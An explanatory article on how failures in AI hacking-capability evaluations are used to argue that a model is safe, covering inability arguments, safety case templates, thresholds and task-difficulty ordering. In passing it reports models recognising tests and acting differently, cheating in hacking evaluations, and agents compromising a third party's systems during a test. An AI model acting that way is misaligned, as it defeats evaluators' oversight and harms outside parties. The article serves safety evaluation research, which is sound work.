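# What failure on the hardest tasks shows about an AI model's dangerous capabilities

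## How failed tests are used to argue that a model is safe

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do when it tries, rather than what it tends to do. AI companies and government institutes run these tests on skills that could cause serious harm, most often hacking. Testers commonly give the model a difficulty ladder, a set of tasks ordered from easy to hard, and record how far it gets. A ceiling failure occurs when a model does well on the easy tasks, succeeds inconsistently on the middle ones, and never completes the hardest. Developers sometimes offer a ceiling failure as evidence of safety, arguing that a model that cannot do the hardest tasks cannot do the harm those tasks represent.

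### What happens in a test

The model in such a test usually works as an agent. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, described agents in a 2025 call for research on evaluations as systems that pursue complex goals with limited supervision. The tester gives the model an instruction and connects it to a computer, normally an isolated one. The model writes a command, and a surrounding program called the scaffold runs it and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes its next command, continuing until it submits an answer or uses up its token budget, which is the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Testers may disable the model's safeguards first, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

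One of the two main forms of hacking test is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. Marking is easy because the model either retrieves the string or doesn't. Many of the public results come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, whose CTFs range from beginner to expert level. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

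Even an expert CTF tests particular skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model can attempt the whole sequence. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from the first survey of a company network to its full takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all 10. A tester who uses a range can therefore report how far a failed attempt got.

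### Why developers need an answer

Much of the interest in failures comes from AI companies' own safety frameworks, which link safeguards to capability thresholds. A company commits to taking certain precautions before going further if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though laws have begun to cover them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its safety practices align with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice.

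Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", the company must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. In hacking, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target, start to finish, from only a high-level goal. Test results are a large part of the evidence for deciding whether a model can do these things.

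For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had not concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, but the doubt led it to pause internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements and to monitor the model's use as an agent for risky actions. After further testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, concluded that the model did meet the threshold.

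When a company applies its rules this way, whoever wants to go without the safeguards must show that the model is safe without them, and a convincing failure on the right task could be enough to show this. The same thing happens outside hacking. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. The thresholds may also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework.

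### From a zero to a safety claim

Suppose a tester gives a model six hacking tasks of rising difficulty and lets it attempt each one ten times.

| | Task 1 (easiest) | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in 10 attempts | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers above are invented, but the pattern is familiar. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 account of tests on OpenAI's model, reports that Astra solved some of the Easy, Medium and Hard challenges in one test suite and none of the Elite ones.

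What does the final zero show? Read narrowly, it shows that this model, with these tools and this token budget, did not solve task 6 in ten tries. "The model is safe" is a much bigger claim, about what could happen outside the test. Getting from one to the other takes four links:

1. The harm needs at least the skill that the hardest task tests.
2. The failure is the model's and not the test's.
3. The partial successes do not add up to the harm by another route.
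4. The conclusion holds for as long as anyone relies on it.

If any one of them fails, the zero score no longer supports the conclusion. Together they are a rough version of what *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls an inability argument, which is the argument that a model is safe because it could not cause the harm even without safeguards.

The harder a task is, the less a model's failure on it shows that the model is safe, because the model may still have enough skill to cause harm. Hard tasks are better suited to showing that a model is dangerous, since success at something that takes world-class experts days is difficult to explain away. Open Philanthropy asked for tasks of roughly that difficulty because it wanted evaluations that could show that a serious risk exists. If task 6 means breaking into a hardened network, and the harm in question requires only breaking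 into a neglected one, then a zero on task 6 is irrelevant and the model's successes on easier tasks are the relevant evidence. Astra, for example, solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges, yet OpenAI had judged it Critical, partly because in expert-led tests it had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. So a model can evidently cross OpenAI's Critical threshold without whatever skills the Elite challenges require.

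The same reasoning makes failure on an easy target more informative. AISI noted in July 2026 that its ranges give the attacker network access from the start, and that they have no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alerts. A model that cannot finish under those conditions would presumably do no better against a defended network, if it failed for lack of skill.

That proviso is the second step in the argument, and it can fail for mundane reasons. Another AISI range, "Cooling Tower", concerns operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, but AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. Token caps can also make a model look less capable than it is. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability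 advancing?*, from May 2026, covers a set of self-contained hacking tasks, six of which AISI estimates would take a human expert more than eight hours. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of those six on every attempt, but not the sixth. Without the cap, it solved the sixth every time as well.

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance, using prompts, tools, extra training and computing budget. Poor elicitation lowers the score even though the model is the same. The model's own conduct can also distort a score. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them than they would in use. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Cheating can raise a score, but it could also lower it. OpenAI describes an incident in which agents running a hacking evaluation compromised a third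 party's systems. A tester who scored such an attempt only on its assigned task might record a failure, even though the attempt showed considerable skill.

Even if task 6 is relevant and the test was fair, the model still succeeded on the other five tasks, and its failure on task 6 is not evidence about what somebody could do with those successes. An attacker can often try again. If the model's true success rate on task 5 is one in ten and attempts are independent, ten tries have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An attacker can also do part of the work by hand. A model that gets two-thirds of the way through an intrusion and then stalls has failed the test, but it may have saved a skilled person most of a day. Some plans also don't require task 6. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team, the group that searches for ways to cause harm with a model, is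 unlikely to think of every strategy. They ask that the team be sufficiently competitive with real attackers. That standard seems reasonable but hard to check.

The last link in the argument is the assumption that a test result still describes the model later. Open Philanthropy describes capability evaluations as closer to snapshots than to guides to future development, and the Cooling Tower results show how quickly they can go out of date. By May, AISI had received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. The conclusion drawn from the April result therefore no longer held for Mythos Preview as a whole. AISI observed that a notable jump in capability does not always require a new model release.

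A model's failure on a test is not a reliable guide to how soon a later model will pass it. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a company network whose design had passed a security review, with no deliberately planted route to compromise. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed to solve it in any attempt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Sol's two successors solved it in every completed run. AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards of all three models. The later successes don't change the finding that Sol failed under those conditions, but they undermine any plan that used its failure to estimate how long defenders had to prepare.

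### A barrier, or nearly there

Two people could accept every number in the six-task table and still disagree about task 6.

One interpretation is that task 6 is a barrier. It may require something the other tasks do not, such as finding a flaw that nobody planted, and a model without that ability would fail however many times it tried. An attack is a sequence of steps, so a single impossible step stops it even if the model handles the rest well. On this view, the successes on tasks 1 to 5 are evidence only about those tasks, and the only direct evidence about task 6 is that the model failed all ten attempts.

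The other interpretation is that the model is close to solving task 6. The scores fall gradually, from 10 to 9, 6, 3 and 1, so a zero on task 6 fits the trend. A model with a small chance of solving the task would often fail ten times in a row. If this model is like that, a larger token budget or the next checkpoint might be enough. Recent results give this view some support. Expert-level CTFs went from unsolved to mostly solved in about a year, and Cooling Tower went from no completions to three in ten between AISI's April and May reports.

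Each view has a gap. Someone who believes in the barrier should be able to name the missing ability and show that attempts stop where it is needed. Cooling Tower would have failed that check, since Mythos Preview was getting stuck somewhere else. Someone who believes the model is close is treating the task numbers as distances, but they only give an order, so task 6 might be slightly harder than task 5 or much harder. The famous cases in which a score of zero later rose aren't a fair sample either, because a task that stays unsolved gives people little to announce. The Zero Energy result fits neither view well, since a barrier would have had to disappear within one generation of models, and gradual progress would have had to skip the stage of occasional success.

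The table alone is not enough to decide between them, because it doesn't show where in task 6 the ten attempts ended, whether the model ran out of tokens or had no approaches left to try, or how much harder task 6 is than task 5.

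## Stating a safety claim that failures can support

The six-task table is also hard to interpret because nobody wrote down, before the test, what a zero on task 6 would prove. Someone who starts from the scores can nearly always find a true statement that they support. If the model had solved task 6 and failed a harder task 7, the developer could have drawn the same conclusion from task 7. It is safer for the developer to write the claim first, by naming the harm, choosing tasks that bear on it, and fixing the score that would count against the model before running the test. OpenAI does part of this under its Preparedness Framework. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", which are scores the company chooses in advance as a sign that a model may have crossed a capability threshold.

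### From a harm to a task

The inability argument starts from an outcome the developer wants to exclude. Clymer and colleagues explain it by comparing an AI system to someone who might steal a diamond. A person in jail can't reach the diamond, an honest person wouldn't take it, and an infant couldn't steal it even if it were unguarded. In an inability argument, the model is like the infant, so the claim has to hold even if anyone can download the model and do what they like with it.

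A red team lists the strategies that users, or the model itself, could use to cause the outcome. For each strategy, it designs a proxy task, which can be tested and stands in for the harmful activity. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is a model stealing the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of a more powerful system. The strategy is to break into the developer's servers over the network, and the proxy task is to find flaws in a login system, given a list of relevant information. The developer must then show that the model fails the proxy tasks even after training on human demonstrations of them. It must also show that this training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.

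A proxy task can rule out a strategy only if a model that can't do the task would also be unable to carry out the strategy. A model that can do the task may still be harmless. For example, finding a login flaw from a list of hints is a small part of stealing a model's weights. A task for ruling out a harm should therefore be no harder than causing the harm, whereas a task for proving danger should be at least as hard. One task can serve both purposes only if it closely matches the real activity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's May 2026 account of how it meets frontier AI laws, similarly states that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't establish that it has.

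### The template, level by level

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI developers.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) outlined such a document for an inability argument about hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They break a broad claim into narrower ones that test results can support. A claim is a statement about the world, for example that the model scored no higher than junior security professionals on a set of tasks. Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as the scores themselves or an independent review of them. A defeater is a reason the claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, governments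 keep some attack methods secret, so a developer's list of possible attacks may have gaps that the developer cannot find through public research.

The top-level objective is that the model poses no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues don't set a numerical threshold because they think nobody can yet evaluate one reliably. They also treat how much risk is acceptable as a value judgement for someone else to make. The objective branches into areas of risk such as hacking and biological weapons. Hacking is then divided into conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and novel attacks, which resemble nothing seen before. Only the argument about conventional attacks rests on capability tests. For novel attacks, the developer relies on monitoring after release, with plans to revise the safety case and take the model offline. Taking the model offline doesn't work once people have downloaded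 the weights.

The template then divides conventional attacks into risk models, each of which combines an actor, a method and a target. In its main example, an AI model helps a "technical non-expert" find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The non-expert might be a data analyst with little or no knowledge of security, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. Uplift generally means how much a model improves what an attacker could do without it, but here it counts only if the model raises the actor to the level of a higher tier. The next tier up is the "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience, followed by practitioners, experts and two grades of nation state.

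For this risk model, the template has two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. Each set has a pass threshold, a score the model must not exceed. The developer must justify the tasks and thresholds with experiments or expert judgement.

Testers next choose an evaluation set-up. They can let the model work alone as an agent, give it hints along the way, or run an experiment in which people attempt the tasks with its help. Goemans and colleagues want the choice to fit the risk model. They point out that an attacker with some technical skill could get better results by building an agent than by chatting with the model. For each set-up, the developer supports the result with evidence that the testers made no serious errors and got the model's best performance.

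### The easiest harm that is still unacceptable

Developers following the template look for all unacceptable risk models and test at least the "easiest", the ones that require the least sophisticated capabilities. Goemans and colleagues reason that if the AI model can't enable even these, it is unlikely to be a serious concern for the others. Failure on easy tasks is therefore evidence of failure on hard ones, but not the reverse. A zero on the hardest task excludes only the harms that need at least that much skill.

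In the running example, suppose that task 3 is to take over a copy of a small firm's server, using a published flaw that the firm never fixed, and that task 6 is to take over a copy of an electricity company's well-defended network. The model's developer might like to make the following two claims.

The model failed all ten attempts at task 6. This supports the claim that, working alone with these tools and this token budget, it cannot take over a well-defended electricity network. The support is limited because ten attempts are not many and a real network may be easier to attack than the replica. But the failures are relevant evidence, because the task matches the harm described in the claim.

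The six successes on task 3 refute the claim that the model cannot help a technical non-expert break into a small firm's neglected server. The model completed the task without help, so a non-expert would only have to start it and rerun it when it failed.

A single break-in like the one at the small firm probably isn't an unacceptable harm by the standards of a framework about catastrophes, but thousands of them might be. The template handles volume poorly because it defines uplift as a rise in skill. Goemans and colleagues say that further work should cover attacks that become larger or more frequent. The High threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does cover volume. A model reaches it by removing bottlenecks to scaling hacking operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. A model could do that without ever completing task 6, and its results on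 tasks 4 and 5 would probably be more informative.

Which failures count therefore depends on how a company words its threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares several. One of Meta's thresholds concerns the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network, so a score of zero on a hardened-network task is direct evidence about it. Microsoft's Critical threshold includes meaningful help for a low-skilled actor in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, and the same score is much weaker evidence about that. Google's refers to "sufficient uplift" for high-impact attacks but names neither an actor nor a target, so a developer would have to specify both before it could identify the easiest case. Jackson and colleagues criticize company thresholds for typically lacking grounding in specific threat models, and the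 criticism seems fair.

Testing the easiest harm first assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for models. A model might fail at a task any apprentice can do and still be very good at finding flaws in large codebases. A cautious developer would test several low-skill risk models that use different methods, rather than only the one that looks easiest to a human.

### Setting the pass threshold

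A model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same tasks. Goemans and colleagues want testers to measure people from the relevant tiers, using only internet search. As an invented example, suppose non-experts solve 20% of the vulnerability-finding tasks and apprentices solve 45%. A model that scores 15% probably has little to offer a non-expert. A model that scores 50% does better than the apprentices, and a non-expert who used it might work at their level. The pass threshold is then 45%, and the safety claim is that the model does not exceed it.

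The baseline is also hard to measure, because volunteers in a study don't have a criminal's motives and may give up sooner. Expert estimates can replace the experiment, but then the threshold depends on how accurate the experts' guesses are. Goemans and colleagues accept that a lack of reliable data on human uplift makes an inability argument less credible.

If the model scores 42%, three points under the threshold, the developer probably shouldn't be satisfied, because the score may rise. In both of its frameworks, OpenAI treats a one-time measurement of capability as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after the test. If new tools add ten points during the period that the safety case covers, the model will reach 52%. To allow for that gain, the developer would have had to set the threshold at 35%, and lower still to allow for error in the baseline. Goemans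 and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds for the same reason.

A safety margin can also be measured in difficulty. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing easier versions of the dangerous task and measuring the gap between the hardest version the model can do and the real task. The running example looks poor by that standard, because the model solved task 5 once. Its margin below task 6 is a single step, and nobody knows how large that step is. A model that had failed every task from 3 upwards would have a much stronger safety case, even though it would also score zero on task 6. Ceiling failures have this problem in general, since a model that succeeds on most of the ladder has little margin left at the top.

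### Below, above or unresolved

A test can leave the tester in one of three positions.

| Finding | Evidence | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to be below the threshold | Failures on tasks no harder than the harm, with a margin | The developer, who wants to go without the safeguards |
| Cannot be ruled out | Not enough to settle the matter either way | Whoever loses under the rule for doubtful cases |
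| Shown to be above the threshold | Successes on tasks at least as hard as the harm, or other direct evidence | Whoever says the model is dangerous; after that, the developer must show that its safeguards are enough |

"Cannot be ruled out" describes the evidence rather than the model, so a weak model that nobody has tested properly belongs in that row too. The rule for doubtful cases therefore affects a developer's incentive to test. A developer who wants to avoid safeguards has a reason to test thoroughly if doubt is enough to trigger them. If safeguards require proof that the model has the dangerous capability, that developer is better off testing as little as possible, which leaves outsiders with less access to find the evidence.

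OpenAI writes in its 2026 framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did so with Astra in August, before further testing settled the question. OpenAI gives this past practice as an example of caution and does not quite promise to continue it. The 2025 Preparedness Framework is less explicit about doubt. Under it, an internal Safety Advisory Group can decide that a model has crossed a threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper investigation. If the automated tests stay under their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action.

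The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also puts the burden on the developer, who "should make a strong argument" that the harm in question will not happen. This standard is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following on its own. For sabotage by misaligned AI systems, Anthropic writes that the argument may rely heavily on the models' limited capabilities while the risk is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably also need monitoring, restrictions and evidence about how the models tend to behave.

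The policy is of limited use for a hacking ladder because its table of thresholds has no entry for hacking. (Jackson and colleagues mention a separate Anthropic document with tiers for it.) Anthropic also says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. That may be realistic when models change so quickly, but it leaves outsiders less able to check that a developer wrote its claim before seeing the scores. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had something closer to a margin rule, which allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

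### Where the template can fail

Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters for the proxy tasks. One is that testers may have an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on, perhaps because the company wants to release it. Writing the claim first only partly solves this, since testers usually know what earlier models found difficult. A developer could fill a ladder with tasks like task 6, include few like task 3, and truthfully report a low average. Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders check the selection, or that testers follow a common standard for tasks.

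Clymer and colleagues go further and propose that independent experts write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case. The idea has a precedent in British military aviation. After an RAF Nimrod crashed, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases so that reviewers would concentrate on what could go wrong.

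The other defeater is that skills may interact, so that separate scores understate what the model can do when it combines them. Suppose a model has one guess to name the flawed file in a program. The right file is often among its top five candidates, but it picks the wrong one and scores below the apprentices. It also scores slightly below them on the exploitation tasks. Given both jobs at once, it could try to exploit all five candidates and keep whichever exploit worked. It might then outperform the apprentices, even though it scored below them on each set of tasks. Tasks that require both skills together could reveal this.

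## Ordering tasks by difficulty

The six tasks in the running example are ordered from easiest to hardest, but that order is someone's judgment. An inability argument uses failure on an easy task as evidence about harder ones, and uses the distance between the hardest task a model can do and the dangerous task as a safety margin. Both inferences depend on the order, so both are unreliable if it is wrong, or if it holds for people but not for models.

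### Timing people

The most direct method is to give each task to human experts and time them. AISI prefers this to the alternatives because it is more objective, but experts are expensive, and by May 2026 AISI had timed people on just over a third of its self-contained hacking tasks. The groups of experts are also small, so a task's time depends partly on who attempted it. A study by Lyptus Research involved ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

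For its remaining tasks, AISI uses experts' estimates of how long a specialist would need. Estimates are quick to collect and can cover tasks that would take days to attempt, but AISI acknowledges that they may be too high or too low. An expert who already knows the solution may well underestimate how long it takes to find.

Hacking competitions are a cheaper source of human solve times. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions and ordered them by first solve time, the time the fastest human team took. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

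First solve times have several faults as a measure of difficulty. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE*, a 2025 proposal for a different scoring method, points out that teams choose when to start a task and may put it off because it earns few points or because they are asleep. Some of the recorded time is spent waiting for a computer to finish a long calculation. Competitions also attract teams of different strengths, so tasks with a first solve time of 40 minutes in two competitions may not be equally difficult. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) adds that the fastest team's time is not a typical expert's time. A task with a first solve time of one hour might take an ordinary professional much longer.

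### The 11-minute line

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on Cybench in 2024, giving each a single attempt per task and at most 15 rounds of action. Without the intermediate questions that Cybench can supply as guidance, the models solved tasks with first solve times of up to 11 minutes, but none with longer times. Zhang and colleagues concluded that first solve time is a strong indicator of difficulty for AI agents.

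The apparent barrier at 11 minutes moved within months. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes, published a joint test of OpenAI's o1, with older models for comparison. In that test, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a 20-minute task and a 32-minute task in all ten attempts. Zhang and colleagues had also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, presumably the same version. The American testers allowed 100 messages per attempt, supplied a tool for decompiling programs, and fixed bugs in some of the tasks. At least part of the barrier therefore came from the test set-up.

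Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports a 100% success rate on Cybench, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues had intended to stay relevant for years. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that models now exhaust such tests in months. Cybench's ordering of tasks by difficulty can still help in judging a weak model, but it can't distinguish between the strongest ones.

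### Judging the task instead

Another approach is to ask an expert what kind of person could solve the task. For the o1 test, UK AISI's reviewers rated each task separately for every skill it needed, using the same tiers as the safety case template of Goemans and colleagues. One task, breaking out of a restricted part of a computer's file system, needed apprentice-level skill in exploitation but only non-expert skill in networking.

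Tiers are convenient for a safety case because the claim about who might benefit is expressed in the same terms. But they are coarse, and a reviewer has to guess what people in each tier can do. The institutes warned that a practitioner-level task may not resemble anything practitioners do at work.

In SOLVE, Irregular's system for scoring difficulty, a judge who knows the solution scores a task from 0 to 10 on each of four measures: how hard the code is to analyse, how hard the flaw is to find, how hard the exploit is to build, and how much specialist knowledge the task needs. A formula combines these scores into a total close to the highest one. A total below 4 means a newcomer could solve the task, and a total of 9 or more means it usually needs top-level skills.

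Irregular compared SOLVE scores with results for 16 tasks from a 2023 competition, using R², the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line fit to another accounts for. R² was 0.83 for the number of teams that solved each task and 0.72 for first solve time, both on logarithmic scales. Those two results had an R² of 0.88 with each other, which left little room for a closer fit. But the task authors' labels, from "beginner" to "hard", also agreed well with SOLVE (0.79), so the main benefit of the extra work of scoring tasks may be a record of what makes each one hard.

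A judge has to know what a flaw is to use SOLVE, so SOLVE can't rate how hard it is to find a flaw that nobody has found yet. This seriously limits its use for a threshold like OpenAI's Critical, which concerns previously unknown flaws.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the method to whole operations. It adds reconnaissance, staying hidden, deceiving people, and planning. The judge divides an operation into steps and scores each one on every capability except planning, using tables that describe what each score means. The score for a step is

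step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^c₅ − 4)

where c₁ to c₅ are the five capability scores. A step that scores 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for staying hidden comes out at 3.2, so the hardest part dominates. The same kind of formula combines the steps, and the judge then adds a fifth of the planning score. Irregular tried this on a published imitation of operations by APT29, a Russian espionage group. The hardest of its ten steps scored 3.4 and the whole operation 5.4.

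Under this formula, length alone adds difficulty. Thirty steps that each score 3.0 would combine to about 6.4, before any addition for planning. Length may add that much difficulty for people, who get tired and lose track, but it isn't obvious that it does for a model that performs easy steps reliably. Irregular says SOLVE+ scores describe difficulty for humans, because difficulty for models is a less established concept.

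### Using models' results to set the order

Testers can infer a task's difficulty from which models solve it, without relying on human judgement. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) does this using results from many models on several sets of tasks. It fits an item response model, which places models' ability and tasks' difficulty on one scale. Roughly, a task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty.

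This order reflects how hard tasks are for models, and it needs no new measurements of how long people take. But it can't rank the tasks that no model has solved, which matter most in a ceiling failure. The results show that these tasks are hard, but not how hard. Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that none of their models solved, because the difficulty estimates would have been unreliable.

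### Counting reversals

Whatever method produced the order, a tester can check it against a model's results by looking for reversals. A reversal is a pair of tasks in which the model solves the one ranked harder and fails the one ranked easier.

Suppose a second model attempts the six tasks ten times each and gets these results.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
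| Successes in 10 attempts | 10 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

A task counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once. The model solved tasks 1, 2, 4 and 5 and failed tasks 3 and 6. Pairing each solved task with each failed one gives 4 × 2 = 8 pairs. Two of these are reversals, because the model solved tasks 4 and 5 but failed task 3, which is ranked easier. The reversal rate is 25%. An order unrelated to difficulty would give about 50%.

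The tester should also check whether success falls from level to level. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* recommends plotting the success rate at each level and finding where the curve crosses a threshold such as 10%. This gives a clear answer only if the curve keeps falling. The second model drops below 10% after task 2, recovers at task 4, and drops below again after task 5, so its level could be 2 or 5. Irregular's method uses several tasks at each level, which makes one odd task less likely to cause this ambiguity.

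The joint o1 report gives results for each Cybench task, so the same check is possible there. These are o1's results with ten attempts at each task.

| First solve time | Number of tasks | Tasks o1 solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 11 minutes | 11 | 11 |
| 12 to 60 minutes | 10 | 5 |
| 61 to 120 minutes | 8 | 2 |
| Over 120 minutes | 11 | 0 |

The success rate falls with each increase in difficulty level. The 18 solved and 22 failed tasks make 396 pairs, of which only 20, or 5%, are reversals, where the solved task had a longer first solve time than the failed one. But most of the 396 pairs compare a very easy task with a very hard one, which almost any sensible order would get right. All 20 reversals are among the 77 pairs in which both tasks have first solve times between 12 minutes and two hours, so the reversal rate in that range is 26%. First solve time worked well for separating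 tasks that take minutes from tasks that take hours, but was much less reliable for ordering tasks of similar length.

Some reversals may be due to luck. The model solved a 36-minute task once in ten attempts, and it might not have solved it at all in another ten. Luck is a poor explanation for another reversal, in which o1 solved a 42-minute cryptography task every time but never solved a 29-minute one.

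### Hard for people, hard for models?

Liu and colleagues found good agreement between human and model difficulty on 170 tasks from METR, a research non-profit. The tasks range from single-step computer operations to AI research engineering. The difficulty inferred from models' results had an R² of 0.81 with the logarithm of human completion time. With Cybench's first solve times, R² was only 0.45, probably because first solve times are a flawed measure and because Liu and colleagues removed the unsolved tasks, which left a narrower range. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also notes that Cybench's difficulty labels do not always match how models perform.

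Difficulty for people and difficulty for agents can also match more closely on hard tasks than on easy ones. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long tasks that an agent performs by operating a computer, 76.3% of the tasks expected to be hard for people were also hard for agents. Of the tasks expected to be easy for people, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard, mainly because of the demands of seeing and using the screen. An agent that fails an easy task because it misreads a screen might still manage a harder task that needs only text.

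Models can also do much better than human times suggest. *AIRTBench* (2025), which tests attacks on AI systems, includes a challenge that 82% of human participants solved, in an average of 41.6 hours. The models that solved it took about a minute. Most of those 41.6 hours were probably time when nobody was working, since the averages for the slowest challenges exceed 2,000 hours. Two of those slowest challenges were not solved by any model, so the human times still gave some indication of difficulty.

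Similar overall scores can hide such differences. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), people completed 76.4% of first attempts at 84 tasks in text-based computer programs, and an agent completed 82.9% of its runs. But the agent did well on five tasks that people mostly failed, and people did well on six that the agent mostly failed. The rank correlation between how long people spent on each task and how much reasoning text the agent produced was 0.62, where 1 means the two orders match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. *HUME* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.52 between human and model scores on language tasks.

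Most of this evidence comes from fields other than hacking, so it can't be used to estimate how often a ladder of hacking tasks is in the wrong order. But it suggests that a tester who orders tasks by how hard they are for humans should expect a fair number of neighbouring tasks to be in the wrong order for models.

### Predicting difficulty from the description

Running many agents on every candidate task is slow and expensive. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tested whether a task's description could replace those runs ("rollouts"). They used 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including Cybench, and the results of 497 agents, each pairing a model with a scaffold. They inferred from these results how hard each task was compared with others in its benchmark, then tried to predict that difficulty without using the results.

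To predict a task's difficulty, the researchers gave its description to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote out its reasoning about the task. They then measured how uncertain smaller language models were about each token of that reasoning, on the theory that harder tasks produce less predictable text. They combined this measure with other clues, such as the description's length and structure, in a regression.

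The predictions were better than chance but not accurate. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.40 when the regression's training data included other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.23 when it did not. Predicting from the length of the description alone gave about 0.1 in both cases. In a separate comparison of regression methods, the best ones put about 68% of pairs in the right order on benchmarks included in the training data and 60% on new ones, where guessing would get 50%. A six-task ladder has 15 pairs, so at 60% accuracy about six would be in the wrong order.

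Krsteski and Meyer also warn about a common way of scoring predictions, which measures how often a successful attempt gets a higher predicted chance of success than a failed one. A predictor that gave every task the same difficulty, and so could not order them, still scored 0.715, where chance is 0.5, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Anyone who uses a difficulty predictor to support a ladder should report how well it orders the tasks themselves.

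Having a language model estimate difficulty is simpler, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Liu and colleagues had two models estimate how long Cybench tasks would take humans. The estimates put the tasks in broadly the right order but were too long. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found an average rank correlation below 0.5 between models' estimates of how hard exam questions would be for students and the actual difficulty. The models' estimates agreed more with each other than with the students' results, so agreement among several models would be weak evidence that an order is right.

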